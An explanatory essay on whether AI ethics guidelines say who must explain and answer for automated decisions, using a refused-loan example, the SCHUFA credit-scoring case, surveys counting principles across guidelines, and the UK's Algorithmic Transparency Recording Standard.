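# Whether AI Ethics Guidelines Say Who Answers for an Automated Decision and Who Must Explain It

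## What AI ethics guidelines are, and what it takes to specify a duty

An AI ethics guideline is a document that sets out principles or recommendations for building or using artificial intelligence, usually without legal force. In these documents, a principle is a general value or aim, such as transparency, fairness or accountability. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them since about 2016. The British government's guide for public-sector teams, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), describes AI ethics as "a set of values, principles, and techniques" to guide moral conduct in developing and using AI systems.

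The documents vary widely in length. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted the words in 21 prominent ones, which ranged from 75 in Microsoft's principles to 108,092 in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE. Six of the 21, including Google's principles and the OpenAI Charter, had fewer than a thousand words. A text of 75 words has room for little more than a list of values, although many long documents are no more exact.

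### Who issues them, and how far they bind

Companies and governments write AI ethics guidelines in roughly equal numbers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 guidelines in a search that ended in April 2019. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, universities and research institutes nine, and intergovernmental bodies eight. The rest included guidelines from non-profits, professional associations, a federation of trade unions and a political party. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, gathered 200 documents and found a similar geographic distribution, with South America, Africa and Oceania together supplying less than 4.5%.

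A list of principles is only one form a guideline can take. *Soft law 2.0* describes an Arizona State University database of 634 programmes published up to the end of 2019. Just over half (344) are recommendations or strategies, 158 are sets of principles, 60 are technical or other standards and 23 are professional codes. The rest are partnerships, certification schemes and voluntary bans.

A guideline's intended audience matters more than its form, because a duty needs someone to owe it. Jobin and colleagues found that 27 of their 84 documents addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, and 13 named no audience. *Soft law 2.0* gives Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines as examples of inward-facing texts. Both documents shape how employees work and let the public know what to expect of each company. The principles of the Organisation for Economic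 Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of 38 countries, are instead meant to influence how everyone else develops and uses AI.

Nearly all AI ethics guidelines are soft law, meaning rules or commitments that guide conduct but that no court will enforce. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes private standards, codes of conduct, best practices and certification programmes under the term. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of their sample as soft law. This is partly because only governments can make binding rules, but even among the governments' own documents, only 18.7% proposed any.

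Soft law can still be enforced. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers and funders could make similar demands of AI companies, but few guidelines rely on such measures. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Staff training counts as a mechanism, so the share that penalise a breach is presumably smaller.

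Hagendorff regards damage to reputation and restrictions on professional membership as weak threats, and he argues that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that no specific laws are necessary. This argument applies better to company documents than to the third or so of programmes that governments led. The European Union has since passed the AI Act, which, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, entered into force on 1 August 2024, when regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing guidelines and recommendations. The EU has already revised the Act once, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

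### Why so many appeared between 2016 and 2019

The growth was sudden. The Arizona State researchers found only 20 programmes from 2001 to 2014. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues examined, 129 came out between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018. This is good evidence of a steep rise, but the evidence for a fall after 2019 is weaker. The Arizona State search and the one by Jobin and colleagues both stopped that year. Corrêa's team started from two inventories, one of which was launched in April 2019 and may over-represent documents from that time.

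Corrêa and colleagues begin their account of the causes with the technology. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. Organisations soon used it in sensitive areas because it produced good results, although theory could not yet explain them. Scandals followed. In 2016 journalists reported racial disparities in COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

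The paper presents these events only as possible causes, and the dates support some better than others. Events in 2018 cannot explain documents published in 2017, but the COMPAS report came early enough to have influenced them. Organisations also had simpler incentives to write guidelines. They can publish a guideline quickly, apply it across borders and amend it at will, while legislation takes years. And an industry facing calls for regulation has an obvious reason to propose regulating itself.

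### A refused loan

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes while relying heavily on the system's output. The developer is the person or organisation that builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

These terms have rough counterparts in EU law. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The phrase "affected persons" appears in the Act's definition of AI literacy, but none of the article's 68 definitions explains it. This matters because the affected person is easy to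 confuse with the user. When a bank runs scoring software, the user is a bank employee, not the person being scored.

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a credit score. It bought the score from a scoring company, which used data from a third firm. A loan officer at the bank looks at the score and confirms the refusal. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and who answers for the decision.

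The scoring company is the developer. The bank is the deployer in the ordinary sense because it uses the system's output in its own work, but a lawyer reading the AI Act might object that the bank only bought a score and that the scoring company ran the system under its own authority. The data firm is harder to place because it neither built nor used the system, and the Act's list of "operators", which includes providers, importers and distributors, has no entry for a firm that supplies only data. The loan officer is the only person who looked at the application, and may know less than anyone else in the chain about how the score was produced.

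A similar case arose in Germany and reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which elements went into the calculation or how much each one weighed. It added that its contractual partners, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

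The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, saw that if only the lender makes the decision, the scoring company has no duty to supply the information that EU data protection law requires for automated decisions. The lender would have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it does not have the information. Each company could lawfully send the applicant to the other.

OQ first complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. In December 2023, the CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in National Law Review). The court also relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of lending practice, in which too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same argument might fail at a bank whose loan officers often overrule the score.

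### Five questions to put to a text

A text specifies a duty when a reader can find in it who owes the duty, what that party must do, to whom, when, and what follows from a breach. These questions are adapted from a political science article, Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), which sorts the shared prescriptions that guide conduct into rules, norms and strategies by parsing the sentences that express them. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) explains the method with one of Ostrom's examples: villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner of the livestock will pay a fine. This sentence is a rule because it contains a party, a word of obligation, an act, a condition (the animals may trample elsewhere) and a sanction. It would be a norm if it lacked the sanction, and a strategy if it also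 lacked the "must not", like calling someone back when the line drops.

Later scholars added a component for the person or thing that receives the action. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) treats a statement about conduct as complete once it has an actor, an act and a context, all of which a coder may infer from the surrounding text. The receiver and the consequence are optional. The five questions are stricter because the applicant needs both. She cannot tell whether the bank owes its reasons to her or to a regulator unless the statement names a receiver, and the bank loses nothing by keeping quiet if there is no consequence. Teaching slides from the Universidad de Zaragoza reproduce an example from the codebook that satisfies all five, in which certified organic farmers must submit a plan to an agency every year or the agency may suspend their certification.

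Many guidelines contain sentences like "AI should be explainable." A more specific duty would read: "A bank that refuses a loan based on a score must give the applicant a written statement of the main reasons within 14 days, or the financial regulator may fine the bank."

| Question | "AI should be explainable" | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | No answer: the subject is a technology | The bank |
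| What must that party do? | No answer: the sentence describes a property, not an act | Give a written statement of the main reasons |
| To whom? | No answer | The applicant |
| When? | No answer | Within 14 days of refusing a loan on the strength of a score |
| What follows from a breach? | No answer | The regulator may fine the bank |

Most real clauses fall in between. Corrêa and colleagues quote one from *ARCC*: "Explain the decisions assisted/made by AI systems when appropriate." The clause commands an act, but they observe that it implies a duty to explain without specifying who has it, and "when appropriate" doesn't specify a time or occasion.

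These questions should also be put to the whole document, since the answer to one of them may be in the preface. The British guide says teams should make their projects "justifiable" by prioritising the transparency of their design process and the interpretability of the model's decisions. That passage alone doesn't make clear who is responsible. But the guide earlier lists its intended readers, from data scientists to departmental leads, and says they should pursue the goal as they design, develop and deploy a system. It therefore answers "who", though at least five job titles share the duty, and loosely answers "when", but it doesn't answer "to whom" or "what follows". What the team must do is also vague, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had failed to prioritise transparency or interpretability.

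The fifth question counts only consequences that would not have occurred without the rule and its enforcement, a criterion Watkins and Westphal attribute to Ostrom. A warning that customers lose trust in opaque systems therefore does not count, because customers may leave whether or not anyone has written a guideline. A text that fails this question can still be useful. Watkins and Westphal studied ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago and found that norms, which carry no formal penalty, were common there and strongly guided what people did. A norm may well influence a conscientious bank, but it gives an applicant no way to make other banks comply.

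A duty can pass all five questions and still be unworkable. The rewritten sentence binds the bank, but if the scoring company keeps its weights secret, as SCHUFA did, the bank may have only the score to offer as a reason. A competent drafter would add a second duty requiring the scoring company to tell the bank which factors most lowered the score, in time for the bank to meet its own deadline.

A text can specify who must explain a decision without specifying who is responsible for it, or the reverse. Suppose the bank obeys the rewritten sentence, and its letter reveals that the data firm had recorded an unpaid debt that the applicant never owed. She now knows why the bank refused her, but the sentence doesn't specify whether the bank, the scoring company or the data firm must remedy the error. Another clause could require the bank, within 30 days of a claim, to compensate any applicant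 it refused because of a false score, or else face a court order. The applicant would then know whom to claim against, but might never learn that her score was false. OQ got neither an explanation nor an acceptance of responsibility from SCHUFA, which kept the weights secret and said that the decision was the lender's.

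## Which principles recur across guidelines, and what the counts show

Several research teams have counted how often different principles appear in large collections of guidelines. Transparency is at or near the top of almost every count, and most documents also mention accountability or responsibility. Far fewer mention anything that someone refused a loan could use, such as an appeal or a remedy.

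### Seven surveys and their results

Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents (87%), justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, the published version of the study, describes a search of grey literature, meaning documents issued outside academic publishing. The team excluded academic and legal texts, labelled relevant passages with codes such as "disclosure" or "liability", and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

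Ienca and Vayena, two of the earlier survey's three authors, then repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Their *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020) found transparency in 101 of 116 documents (87%) and responsibility in 79 (68%). These results closely match the earlier ones but only weakly confirm them, because the second survey used the first as one of its sources of documents and sorted its findings into the same eleven principles.

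Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, chose only 36 prominent documents so that readers could compare them side by side. They recorded narrow principles and grouped them under eight themes. As Corrêa and colleagues report, all 36 documents touched on fairness, 97% (35 documents) on accountability and 94% (34) on transparency and explainability. Professional responsibility, a separate theme, appeared in 78% (28).

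The published version of Hagendorff's study covers 22 guidelines. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, he excluded documents of purely national significance, documents on only one aspect of AI, and corporate policies that the media had not made well known. Other authors report his results differently, with accountability appearing in either 77% or at least 90% of the guidelines, and transparency in either 68% or 73%.

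Franzke's *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022) examined 70 documents that universities, non-governmental organisations and companies published between 2017 and 2020. The values that appeared most often were transparency, privacy and security, and accountability was not in the top three.

Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, were more interested in disagreement. They chose 40 documents from 2016 to 2019, in roughly equal numbers from public bodies, experts and companies, and reviewed each one twice. They counted 49 principles because they separated several that other teams had merged. Transparency appeared in 39 of the 40 documents, explainability and responsibility in 31 each, and accountability in 30.

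Corrêa and colleagues conducted the largest of these surveys. Ten researchers divided up the 200 documents and coded them by hand. One team member then went through all 200 again, which made the coding more consistent but also more dependent on one person's judgement. Of the team's 17 groups of principles, the one containing transparency, explainability and auditability ranked first. Accountability, grouped with liability, was also among the top five.

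| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Accountability or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 73 (87%) | 60 (71%), as one principle |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 34 (94%), with explainability | Accountability 35 (97%); professional responsibility 28 (78%) |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 68% or 73%; accounts differ | Accountability 77% or at least 90%; accounts differ |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 101 (87%) | 79 (68%), as one principle |
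| Rudschies and colleagues | 40 | 39 (98%); explainability 31 (78%) | Accountability 30 (75%); responsibility 31 (78%) |
| Franzke | 70 | In the top three | Outside the top three |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | First, with explainability and auditability | In the top five, with liability |

Corrêa and colleagues found that transparency was outside the top ten principles in documents from 2014 and took first place from accountability in 2018. The 2014 ranking rests on very few documents. They suggest that transparency may have risen because researchers already had techniques for interpreting models, and it is easier to show concern about a problem when one has some idea how to solve it. Another possible explanation, mentioned by Jobin and colleagues, is that some philosophers regard transparency as a condition for achieving other principles, which would be a reason to include it in documents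 about fairness or accountability. Neither explanation has much evidence behind it yet.

### From accountability to a remedy

Fjeld and colleagues also counted the narrower principles within each theme. Under accountability, the numbers fall steeply as the demands become more exact.

| What the document mentions | Share | Documents out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything within the accountability theme | 97% | 35 |
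| Accountability by name | 69% | 25 |
| Liability or legal responsibility | 31% | 11 |
| An ability to appeal | 22% | 8 |
| A remedy for an automated decision | 11% | 4 |

The last two rows matter most to the loan applicant. An appeal would let her contest the refusal, and a remedy would put right the harm if the refusal was wrong. Only eight of these prominent documents mention appeals and only four mention remedies, and even these may not specify who must hear the appeal or provide the remedy.

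A document counts towards the theme if it contains any of the narrower principles, so the theme's total can't be lower than the total for any one of them. This may explain the drop from 35 to 25, but it can't explain the drop from 25 to 4, because both of those totals are for single principles.

The rows are also separate demands, so a document can offer an appeal without mentioning liability. They differ in cost as well as exactness, since a company that promises a remedy may have to pay for it, while endorsing accountability commits it to very little. Issuers could therefore have produced the same numbers by avoiding expensive promises, even if they don't mind exact ones. Fjeld and colleagues picked 36 prominent documents rather than a random sample, so the percentages describe those documents and are only a rough guide to the hundreds of others.

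Figures from Rudschies and colleagues show a similar decline under transparency. Transparency appears in 39 of their 40 documents, and explainability in 31. Intelligibility, the principle that people who deploy, use or oversee a system should be able to understand it and its decisions, appears in 22, based on the shares they give for each type of issuer. Even this principle might not help the loan applicant, since she doesn't deploy, use or oversee the scoring system.

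Their results also vary with the type of issuer. Converted from percentages to numbers of documents, they are as follows.

| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies (12) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Intelligibility | 9 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Responsibility | 10 | 13 | 8 | 31 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 | 30 |

At least 11 of the 12 company documents mention transparency, since only one of the 40 documents omits it. Six company documents mention explainability and three mention intelligibility. Company documents are also much less likely than the others to mention contestability, the ability of people to challenge a decision. This pattern fits the idea that issuers avoid demands that would burden them, although 12 documents are too few to prove it.

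Rudschies and colleagues also observe that the principles companies mention most often tend to be ones that legislation already covers, such as privacy and non-discrimination. They quote the French data protection authority, which complained that such ethics texts often serve only to restate legal standards. A high count for privacy may therefore reflect existing law more than any new commitment.

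### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys group principles differently. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under responsibility if it mentioned responsibility, accountability, liability or acting with integrity. They placed remedy, redress and the chance to challenge a decision under justice and fairness, while Fjeld and colleagues placed appeals and remedies under accountability. A guideline whose only relevant clause gave the applicant a right to appeal would count towards fairness in the first survey and accountability in the second.

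Merging principles can also raise the totals. If Rudschies and colleagues had treated responsibility and accountability as one principle, they would have found it in at least 31 of their 40 documents and possibly in all 40, depending on how many name both. Corrêa and colleagues merged explainability with auditability, so a document that calls for outside inspections but not explanations counts the same as one that calls for explanations. Yet the applicant would learn nothing about her own refusal from an audit report sent to a regulator.

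The counts also depend on which documents are sampled. In Rudschies and colleagues' sample, explainability appears in half of the company documents and in 89% of the rest. A sample with equal numbers from the two groups would give about 70%, and a sample without companies would give 89%. Franzke's 70 documents came from universities, non-governmental organisations and companies, so her results are weak evidence about governments. Ienca and Vayena included governments but excluded intergovernmental organisations, and therefore the OECD's principles.

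Some issuers appear more than once among the 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, so the count overstates the number of independent opinions. The survey includes two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and three annual reports by one research institute, AI Now. It also includes a report from a House of Lords committee and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology. These texts make recommendations, but few readers would call them ethics guidelines.

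Language limits every survey. Rudschies and colleagues read only English documents. Ienca and Vayena worked in seven European languages and found three documents from China. Corrêa and colleagues worked in five languages and found 11 documents from China and one from India. They could include a document from either country only if they found a version in a language they read, so they warn against concluding that these countries neglect AI ethics. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they write that their findings "only scratch the surface" of the global picture.

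Hagendorff's study shows that even one survey can acquire several sets of results:

- The *State of AI Ethics Report* gives 82% for privacy and for fairness, 77% for accountability and 73% for transparency.
- Corrêa and colleagues give 77% for each of the first three and 68% for transparency.
- Rudschies and colleagues report that privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in at least 90% of the guidelines.

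The first two accounts differ by at most one document on each principle. In a sample of 22, 82% is 18 documents and 77% is 17, while 73% is 16 and 68% is 15. The third account differs more, since 90% of 22 would require 20 documents. That higher figure may come from the first version of Hagendorff's paper, released in March 2019, if that version used a different sample. The first two accounts agree that accountability was more common than transparency, the reverse of what Jobin and colleagues found.

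### Why a mention is not a requirement

All these surveys record only whether a principle is present, so a passing reference counts as much as a detailed procedure. Rudschies and colleagues first tried to separate the principles a document listed from those it only implied. Some documents had just one kind and others had both, which made comparison difficult, so they counted both kinds as mentions. They also note that guidelines use the word "principle" for different kinds of things. Equality is a value, for example, while auditability is a practical requirement for achieving something else.

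Automated counting makes the problem worse. To compare regions, Ienca and Vayena supplemented their reading with an automated search for words linked to each principle, and a single match marked the principle as present. The search words for transparency include "communication" and "showing", which almost any long document will contain, so the longest guidelines have far more chances to match than the shortest.

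A guideline can even mention a principle while rejecting it. Jobin and colleagues describe one that recommends requiring AI to fulfil public expectations rather than to be understandable. A keyword search would still count it as mentioning understandability. Most documents presumably support the principles they name, but this example shows that the 73 documents counted under transparency may not all recommend the same thing, or anything an applicant could use.

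The meaning of a shared word also varies in less extreme cases. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability, and differ on which people or organisations should bear it. On transparency, some documents call for the publication of source code and others for information about a system's limitations or about investments in AI. The applicant could receive all three and still not know why the bank refused her. Corrêa and colleagues cite a guide to responsible AI under which people "must be enabled to look under the hood" of a system. This wording doesn't specify who may look or who has to let them, though it sounds more forceful than "AI should be explainable".

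Rudschies and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for identifying "core" principles by frequency, because disagreement among issuers can keep an important principle off the list. In their sample, freedom appears in 19 of the 28 documents from public bodies and experts but in none of the 12 from companies, so its overall count of 19 out of 40 is low only because companies left it out. Similarly, the four mentions of a remedy in the sample of Fjeld and colleagues show that few issuers promised one, but that is no reason to think a remedy matters less than the principles every issuer was willing to endorse.

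Corrêa and colleagues came closer to measuring requirements when they classified whole documents by legal force and practical content. They found that 98% of the 200 documents, or about 196, were soft law, and that nine (4.5%) proposed binding rules. The two groups add up to more than 200 because a document could belong to both, and at least five did. A proposed rule is not yet law, so even those nine may have given an applicant nothing to enforce.

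Only four documents, 2% of the sample, contained practical implementations, by which the team meant tools for putting principles into effect, such as self-assessment questionnaires or algorithms that reduce bias in a model. Hagendorff's smaller sample also had few. Corrêa and colleagues put the share at 9%, which would be two documents, while the *State of AI Ethics Report* counts one. Neither survey measured how many guidelines specify a duty. Counting tools doesn't measure this, because a document could require a bank to send an applicant its reasons within 14 days without supplying any tool. The 2% figure does show that issuers rarely gave people tools to carry out the principles they stated.

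### Whether the pattern has changed since 2020

Most of the guidelines behind these counts predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of the EU's AI Act. Ienca and Vayena searched until 1 March 2020 and found fewer documents from 2019 than from 2018. Franzke's sample ends in 2020, and the sample of Rudschies and colleagues ends in 2019. The largest survey consists mostly of pre-2020 documents.

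A newer and larger survey, *Governing AI in the World of Work*, covers 245 guidelines from public and private bodies. It used large language models to sort their contents into seven topic clusters and to examine how the documents discuss work. Again, some principles were more prominent than others. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can take account of the sentence around a word, but it can also misread the sentence, and the result depends on how the researchers phrase their question.

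The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets international labour standards, drew on this survey in an October 2026 working paper. Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 245 guidelines (at least 148) discuss AI in the context of work, while fewer than 20% (at most 48) mention the ILO or its standards. *Governing AI in the World of Work* adds that slightly more refer to the ILO's basic principles on labour rights without naming them.

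This resembles the decline that Fjeld and colleagues found under accountability. Many guidelines raise the general concern, but far fewer connect it to existing rules. In the working paper, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan argue that the ILO's commitments have a clarity that most AI ethics frameworks lack, partly because supervisory bodies back them. Both work for the ILO and have an interest in its standards, but the difference they describe is real. Several early guidelines could not have cited a detailed law on AI because none existed, whereas international labour standards were already about a century old.

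The 60% figure may not mean that issuers now pay more attention to workers. Corrêa and colleagues list labour rights and technological unemployment among the subjects that Hagendorff found neglected, but that finding is hard to compare with the 60% figure because discussing work in any way is a much easier test to pass than including labour rights as a principle. The collection of 245 documents may also contain many of the same texts from 2017 to 2019 that the earlier teams read.

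The reported results from the 245 guidelines do not include counts for appeals, remedies or legal responsibility. They give no reason to think the gap between general and specific demands has closed. Testing this directly would require coding appeals, remedies and legal responsibility separately, as Fjeld and colleagues did, using only guidelines written since 2020.

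## Transparency: what is to be disclosed, and to whom

Guidelines use the word "transparency" for at least four kinds of disclosure. An organisation can tell people that it uses AI, describe in general terms how a system works, publish the system's data or code, or disclose who runs the system and for what purpose. A bank could do all four without telling an applicant why it turned her down.

The simplest disclosure is notice. A bank's application form, for example, could state that software scores every applicant. A rejected applicant would then know that software had a part in the decision, which she might otherwise never think to ask about. But successful applicants read the same statement, so it can't explain why she was rejected.

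An applicant learns more from a general description. The scoring company might explain on its website that it estimates the chance of default from payment history, existing debts and the length of a person's credit record. SCHUFA, for example, gave OQ an outline of its method. The applicant could then guess which factor had counted against her, but she would probably guess wrong if the cause was a debt the data firm had recorded by mistake.

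Publishing data or code may be the most demanding form of disclosure for a company and the least useful to a loan applicant. To reproduce her score from the code, she would also need the model's learned weights, the data the company held on her and the skill to run the program. Releasing the records used to build the model could expose other borrowers' finances. Such disclosure mainly helps researchers and auditors, who can test whether a system treats some groups of applicants worse than others.

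The bank could also name the scoring company and the data firm, and state that it uses scores to limit its losses from unpaid loans. This is probably the most useful disclosure for an applicant who wants to complain, because she would know where to write. She still wouldn't know what to complain about, because the reason for her refusal lies in how the system treated her own record, which guidelines usually discuss under explainability.

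### What the guidelines want disclosed

Many of the documents Jobin and colleagues surveyed ask developers and deployers to disclose more information, but the survey cites only a few documents for each kind.

| Information to disclose | Documents cited |
|---|---|
| The system's limitations | 7 |
| How data is used | 4 |
| Source code | 3 |
| Laws | 2 |
| Investments in AI | 2 |
| The use of AI | 1 |
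| The evidence for using AI | 1 |
| Possible impact | 1 |
| Responsibility for AI | 1 |

Even the most common item is supported by fewer than a tenth of the documents that mention transparency. However, the survey's citations may be examples rather than full counts. Ten documents connect transparency with interaction between people and AI, and some of them presumably want people to know when they are dealing with a machine, but the survey cites only one under "use of AI".

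The survey cites only one document for disclosing who is responsible, the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a campaign coalition, The Public Voice, published in 2018. Yet most of the guidelines in the survey mention responsibility or a related idea. Even if several times as many documents call for this disclosure, most issuers that endorse responsibility do not ask anyone to publish who bears it.

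The intended audience also varies. One document calls for explanations in non-technical terms, which would suit the applicant. Two call for explanations that humans can audit, which would suit an inspector. Data protection authorities and non-profits are the main supporters of audits, while proposals for technical solutions come mostly from the private sector.

National guidelines are no more settled. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, compared one document from each of the ten countries they identified as AI leaders using the 2023 Global AI Index. They used the first suitable document Google returned for each country and extracted the passages that mention transparency or explainability. These passages range from 73 to 601 words per country and total 1,791, so about a third of the material comes from one country. Two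 people coded the text separately before agreeing on a set of codes.

Hooper and Lunn sorted their findings into two themes, AI developers and AI users. For developers, the documents discuss cost, monitoring and the need to keep improving a system. Israel's policy warns that broad requirements to explain could be expensive and might inhibit innovation. For users, the documents emphasise clear communication and protecting personal information. Explainability came up more often than transparency, which Hooper and Lunn say is because transparency is the umbrella term.

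The loan applicant fits neither theme well. Hooper and Lunn define users as non-developers who interact with AI systems, which at the bank means the loan officer. The themes are the researchers' own, so they don't prove that ten governments overlooked affected people. Israel's policy, for example, defines explainability as the ability to explain how a system operates "or to provide the reasons for a specific AI-based decision". Reasons for the decision would help the applicant, but because of the "or", a bank could satisfy the definition with a general description of the system.

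The study is small, and Hooper and Lunn acknowledge that they used only documents available in English and that some were national strategies rather than ethics guidelines. One text they quote appears to come from Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, rather than a government. The study is better evidence of how briefly these documents treat the subject than of how national policies differ.

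### Whether transparency is valuable in itself

Guidelines may disagree about what to disclose partly because they rarely settle what disclosure is for. Jobin and colleagues quote Turilli and Floridi's *The ethics of information transparency* (2009), which argues that transparency is "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles" rather than an ethical principle in its own right. Disclosure can support accountability and informed consent, which depend on information, but it can also damage privacy, which restricts the flow of information.

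On this view, whether a bank is transparent enough depends on what the information should make possible. To let applicants correct errors, the bank should show each one the data it holds on her. To detect discrimination, a regulator needs results for thousands of applicants and has little use for a letter to any one of them. Publishing more can even defeat the purpose, as when fraudsters use details of a fraud check to learn how to pass it.

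Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), doubt that disclosure achieves as much as its supporters expect. The ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then make its owner change. But an organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part, and one that has nothing to fear from exposure can carry on as before. Disclosure also shifts work onto individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and act on it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology, not just the inside of the software.

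Suppose the scoring company announces that it lowers the scores of people who live in certain postcodes, and the applicant objects that this is unfair. If no law forbids the practice and every local lender buys the same score, the company can admit to it without changing anything.

The two positions are compatible, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. The objection is strongest against guidelines that treat publication as accountability, but it would go too far if it implied that information is useless to people without formal power. Journalists could report the racial disparities in COMPAS because they had obtained defendants' scores, and their report influenced years of debate. But courts kept using the software, as one would expect from Ananny and Crawford's argument.

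### Public registers of algorithms

A public register is a published list in which organisations describe the algorithmic tools they use. This is a more specific form of transparency than most guidelines contain. The British government introduced its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes what a record should contain. Those contents are compared below with the four kinds of disclosure.

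| Disclosure | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| That AI is in use | The tool's name, a short description and a contact address |
| How it works in general | The type of model, its performance, and how staff use and review its output |
| Data or code | A description of the data and any sensitive attributes, with a link if the data is public |
| Who runs it and why | The organisation, team, senior responsible owner and suppliers; the tool's purpose and expected benefits |

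Other fields cover risks, impact assessments, and appeals. A body must complete the appeals field if the tool makes the kind of solely automated decision that UK data protection law restricts. Otherwise, it can explain in a sentence why no appeals process is necessary.

A record therefore identifies an owner, but by job title rather than by name. In the guidance's fictional example, a council uses software to allocate school places, and the senior responsible owner is the "Head of Education Division". The owner should be accountable for the tool's use, not just its technical delivery. The contact address belongs to a team because individuals leave. If there are several suppliers, the record should ideally state what each is responsible for. A record like this for the loan system would reveal the data firm's role as well as the scoring company's.

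The standard answers most of the five questions. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to government departments and to public agencies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly, once it reaches the pilot stage. This includes tools that only score people within a wider process, so a department must publish a record even if an official confirms each score. The policy does not cover banks.

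The consequence of a breach is less certain. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray described the standard as a policy mandate rather than a legal requirement. The government enforces it through spending controls, and a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. Under earlier guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that declines to make this commitment must explain why, but its request is not automatically refused. Practice may have become stricter since then, but a check on new spending puts little pressure on a department that already has its tool and needs no more money.

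The policy also lets departments withhold whatever they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, including some commercially sensitive material. It discourages broad use of this exemption and tells departments to warn suppliers, before signing a contract, how much they will have to disclose. A supplier as secretive as SCHUFA might keep its exact weights private, but it would have trouble keeping the whole tool off the register.

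### How many public bodies comply

The number of records rose sharply after the standard became mandatory. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months and only six in the more than two years of mostly voluntary use before that. By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The latest count, an unofficial one in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies.

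Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because the number of records that should exist is unknown. Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in government, and each organisation draws up its own list of the tools that need a record. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. This leaves out the agencies, tools adopted later and tools that departments failed to notice.

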